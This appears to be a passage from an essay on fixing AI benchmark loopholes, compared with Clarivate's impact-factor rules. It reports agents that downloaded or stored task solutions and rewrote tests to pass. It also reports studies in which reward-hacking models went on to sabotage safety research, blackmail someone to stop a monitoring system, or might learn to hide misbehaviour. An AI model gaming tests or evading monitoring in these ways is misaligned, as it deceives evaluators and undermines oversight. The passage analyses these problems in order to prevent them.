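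In 2020 Clarivate began comparing each journal with others in its category instead of with the whole database. This was sensible, since Nisonger had found self-citation more than twice as common in library science as in genetics. Clarivate also began looking at the citations a journal gives as well as those it receives, according to its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026). It suppressed 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, and Retraction Watch (2024) counts ten suppressions in 2021 and three in 2022. The old thresholds no longer seem to apply, since two journals on the 2025 list would have fallen just short of them: the *Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics*, with 49% self-citations, and the *Russian Chemical Bulletin*, with a 17% shift in rank.

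Critics say a threshold allows any manipulation below it. Davis's main example, also in The Scholarly Kitchen, is *Land Degradation & Development*, whose editor allegedly pressed authors to cite the journal and had to resign. Its impact factor rose from 3.089 in 2014 to 8.145 in 2015. Self-citations made up 33% of the counted citations, well below 50%. A second journal, *Solid Earth*, supplied many more citations, but too few of them were to recent articles to meet the test for citation stacking. *Land Degradation & Development* therefore kept its impact factor, although Davis calculates it would have been 3.982 without the two practices.

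Defenders reply that Clarivate can measure distortion the same way for every journal but can rarely prove intent. Quaderi, editor-in-chief of Clarivate's citation database, writes in *The positive case for suppression* that the company assumes no motive, because the distortion misrepresents a journal's influence whatever caused it. Publishers can appeal with data, and two succeeded in 2020 by showing a scholarly reason for the self-citations.

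The defenders are right about intent, but the critics' example shows a flaw in the rule, which doesn't add self-citation and stacking together. By Davis's figures, the two together supplied (8.145 − 3.982)/8.145, or 51%, of the journal's impact factor. Adding them would have put the journal above the 50% level without anyone having to judge the editor's motives. Davis doesn't give the shift in rank, so it isn't clear whether the journal would have met that test too.

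### A fix with a small effect

In 2025 Clarivate stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the change affected 1% of journals, none of which lost their impact factors. In an edition as large as 2026's, 1% would be about 226 journals.

Clarivate's guide gives two invented examples. In the first, a journal with 10 articles and 10 citations loses two citations, and its impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8. In the second, a journal with 1,015 articles loses four of its 4,810 citations, but its impact factor stays at 4.7 because Clarivate rounds to one decimal place. Removing a few citations can therefore change a small journal's impact factor substantially without changing a large journal's published figure.

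The fix is reasonable despite its small average effect because it takes little work. Clarivate already records which papers have been retracted, so it can subtract their citations without collecting new data or judging anyone's motives. A ranking's operator doesn't need strong evidence of distortion before making a correction like this.

### What each remedy costs

Most fixes for AI benchmarks are more expensive, and the cost depends on which part of the test has to change.

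| Remedy | What the operator has to pay for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish both scores | An audit and an adjusted score for each entrant | Readers ignore the adjusted score |
| Penalize flagged runs | A judge for all passing runs, plus checks and appeals | False flags reorder close entrants |
| Repair the grader | New grading code, applied to stored answers | The operator may not have kept the answers |
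| Repair the task or its environment | New task files and a rerun of every entrant | Some old models are no longer available |
| Retire the test | A replacement test | New scores are not comparable with old ones |

Publishing both scores suits a ranking whose users make different decisions. Ludo Waltman, who works on journal metrics at Leiden University, told Davis that any suppression rule would be arbitrary, and that providers should publish metrics for every journal alongside statistics that help readers spot gaming. But a defender of Clarivate said in the comments that its reports had included self-citation data since the 1970s and that few people had looked at them. An operator that believes the adjusted score is better should probably use it for the default order.

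The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard shows what penalties involve in practice. Entrants must submit a full log of every passing attempt, and a model judge reads every log. An attempt that exploited a loophole scores zero, though the entrant can challenge the finding. Terminal-Bench promised to release the judge so that entrants could check their runs before submitting. When the agent ForgeCode downloaded solutions into its instruction file, the maintainers changed the scores for those attempts to zero. They removed another agent, Pilot, from the leaderboard because its developer had uploaded the tests with it, but invited the developer to resubmit.

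Appeals are essential when scores are close. On the later Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%. With 74 tasks and apparently five attempts at each, the lead is about two attempts out of 370. Harbor's recommended judge has an error rate of about 1%, so it would wrongly flag one or two of Sol's roughly 127 passes, which could decide first place. People should check any flag that would change the winner.

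An earlier breach took less work to resolve. In 2025 an agent called OB-1 seemed to qualify for first place, but its developer had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed only five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers replaced its score with a footnote until the developer reran it under the correct limits, and it came first again. The extra time did not seem to have changed the winner, but a rerun that closes one loophole can't rule out others. Terminal-Bench later removed OB-1 for storing encrypted solutions inside the agent, and it doesn't say whether the rerun version contained them.

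Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show what has to be redone after a repair. A change to the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or environments changed and entrants must run again. A change to the second means only the grader changed, so the operator can regrade old answers. A change to the third means old scores still stand. To make regrading possible, Terminal-Bench saves what each agent produced and grades it in a separate container, which also prevents many exploits.

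Regrading stored runs can find large errors with little effort. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose 4,320 stored runs nobody could reproduce, because the provider didn't keep fixed versions of the models. Replaying the stored runs to correct the grading cut the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which of the four agents were in the leading group.

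The number of faulty tasks is a poor guide to whether a repair will change the order. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, fixed defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is each entrant's change in rank and n the number of entrants. Their ρ of 0.958 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about 1.6 places. *SWE-ABS* (2026) made the tests in SWE-bench Verified stricter and got a ρ of only 0.79 across 30 agents, a typical move of between five and six places. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark's tests had given 0.98.

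Automation could reduce the work of making repairs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could exploit 323 of 1,968 agent tasks when given only the task description. In their method, one model attacks the grader and another repairs it, so people don't have to patch each task by hand. Entrants can also share the work, as the developers of Laguna did when they sent their repairs for leaked project history to the benchmarks' official maintainers.

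Retiring a benchmark makes sense when repairing it would take more work than building a new one, or when it no longer separates the entrants. Individual tasks can also be retired. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, including two with public solutions and two that every current model could solve, and repaired another 19.

### Reasons to fix a loophole that hardly changes ranks

A loophole that doesn't distort today's ranking can start to do so when a model that exploits it more is added. Cursor found much larger gaps for newer Claude models than for an older one, but newer models don't always exploit loopholes more. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The scenarios were designed to test for cheating, so rates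 on an ordinary benchmark may be very different. But if models differed even a tenth as much there, a loophole could easily reverse a close ranking.

A loophole can also distort a decision that doesn't depend on rank. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. If a safety rule required extra precautions above 40 hours, whether the rule applied to Sol would depend on that choice, even if Sol ranked first either way.

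The case for a fix is strongest when developers also use the tasks for training, because a model rewarded for cheating can learn to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. They reproduced the effect with the open model Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinting at ways to pass without solving them. The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained on a repaired version of the tasks did not become more misaligned in this way.

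Telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable also largely prevented the wider misbehavior, but the model still learned to cheat. By the end of training, the cheating models used an exploit in nearly every attempt, so the experiment can't show what effect a rarely used loophole would have.

A loophole used in 1% of solutions would barely change a leaderboard, but it may still do harm if those solutions become training data. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from o4-mini, keeping every one that passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests. The researchers trained smaller models on the full set and then rewarded them for passing. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, though it did not learn to cheat when it was rewarded without first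 being trained on the solutions. Cheating also carried over to other programming tests. Not every model was susceptible, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

An evaluator who uses the repaired test for the ranking still has a good reason to keep the flawed one, because it can help monitor how often models cheat. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was overt enough to detect, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they could have learned to hide it.

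### When to measure again

An operator can automatically check whether each published lead is still larger than the leader's exploited share c. The leaderboard can store c for each entrant and prompt a new estimate whenever a lead that matters falls below the leader's c. A strong new entrant can cause this even if nobody has changed how they use the loophole.

A new entrant also needs its own audit, since it may use the loophole at a very different rate from its rivals. An old entrant with a new harness or prompt needs one too. The operator should measure again when someone publishes solutions to the tasks, or when a developer starts using the benchmark for training or a safety decision.

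Regular reviews are useful even without such a trigger, because entrants can find loopholes that the existing checks miss. Clarivate analyses new citation data every year, and it changed its method in 2020 partly because new kinds of citation networks had appeared. When it finds a suspicious pattern that its suppression tests don't cover, it publishes an expression of concern so that readers can examine the data themselves.
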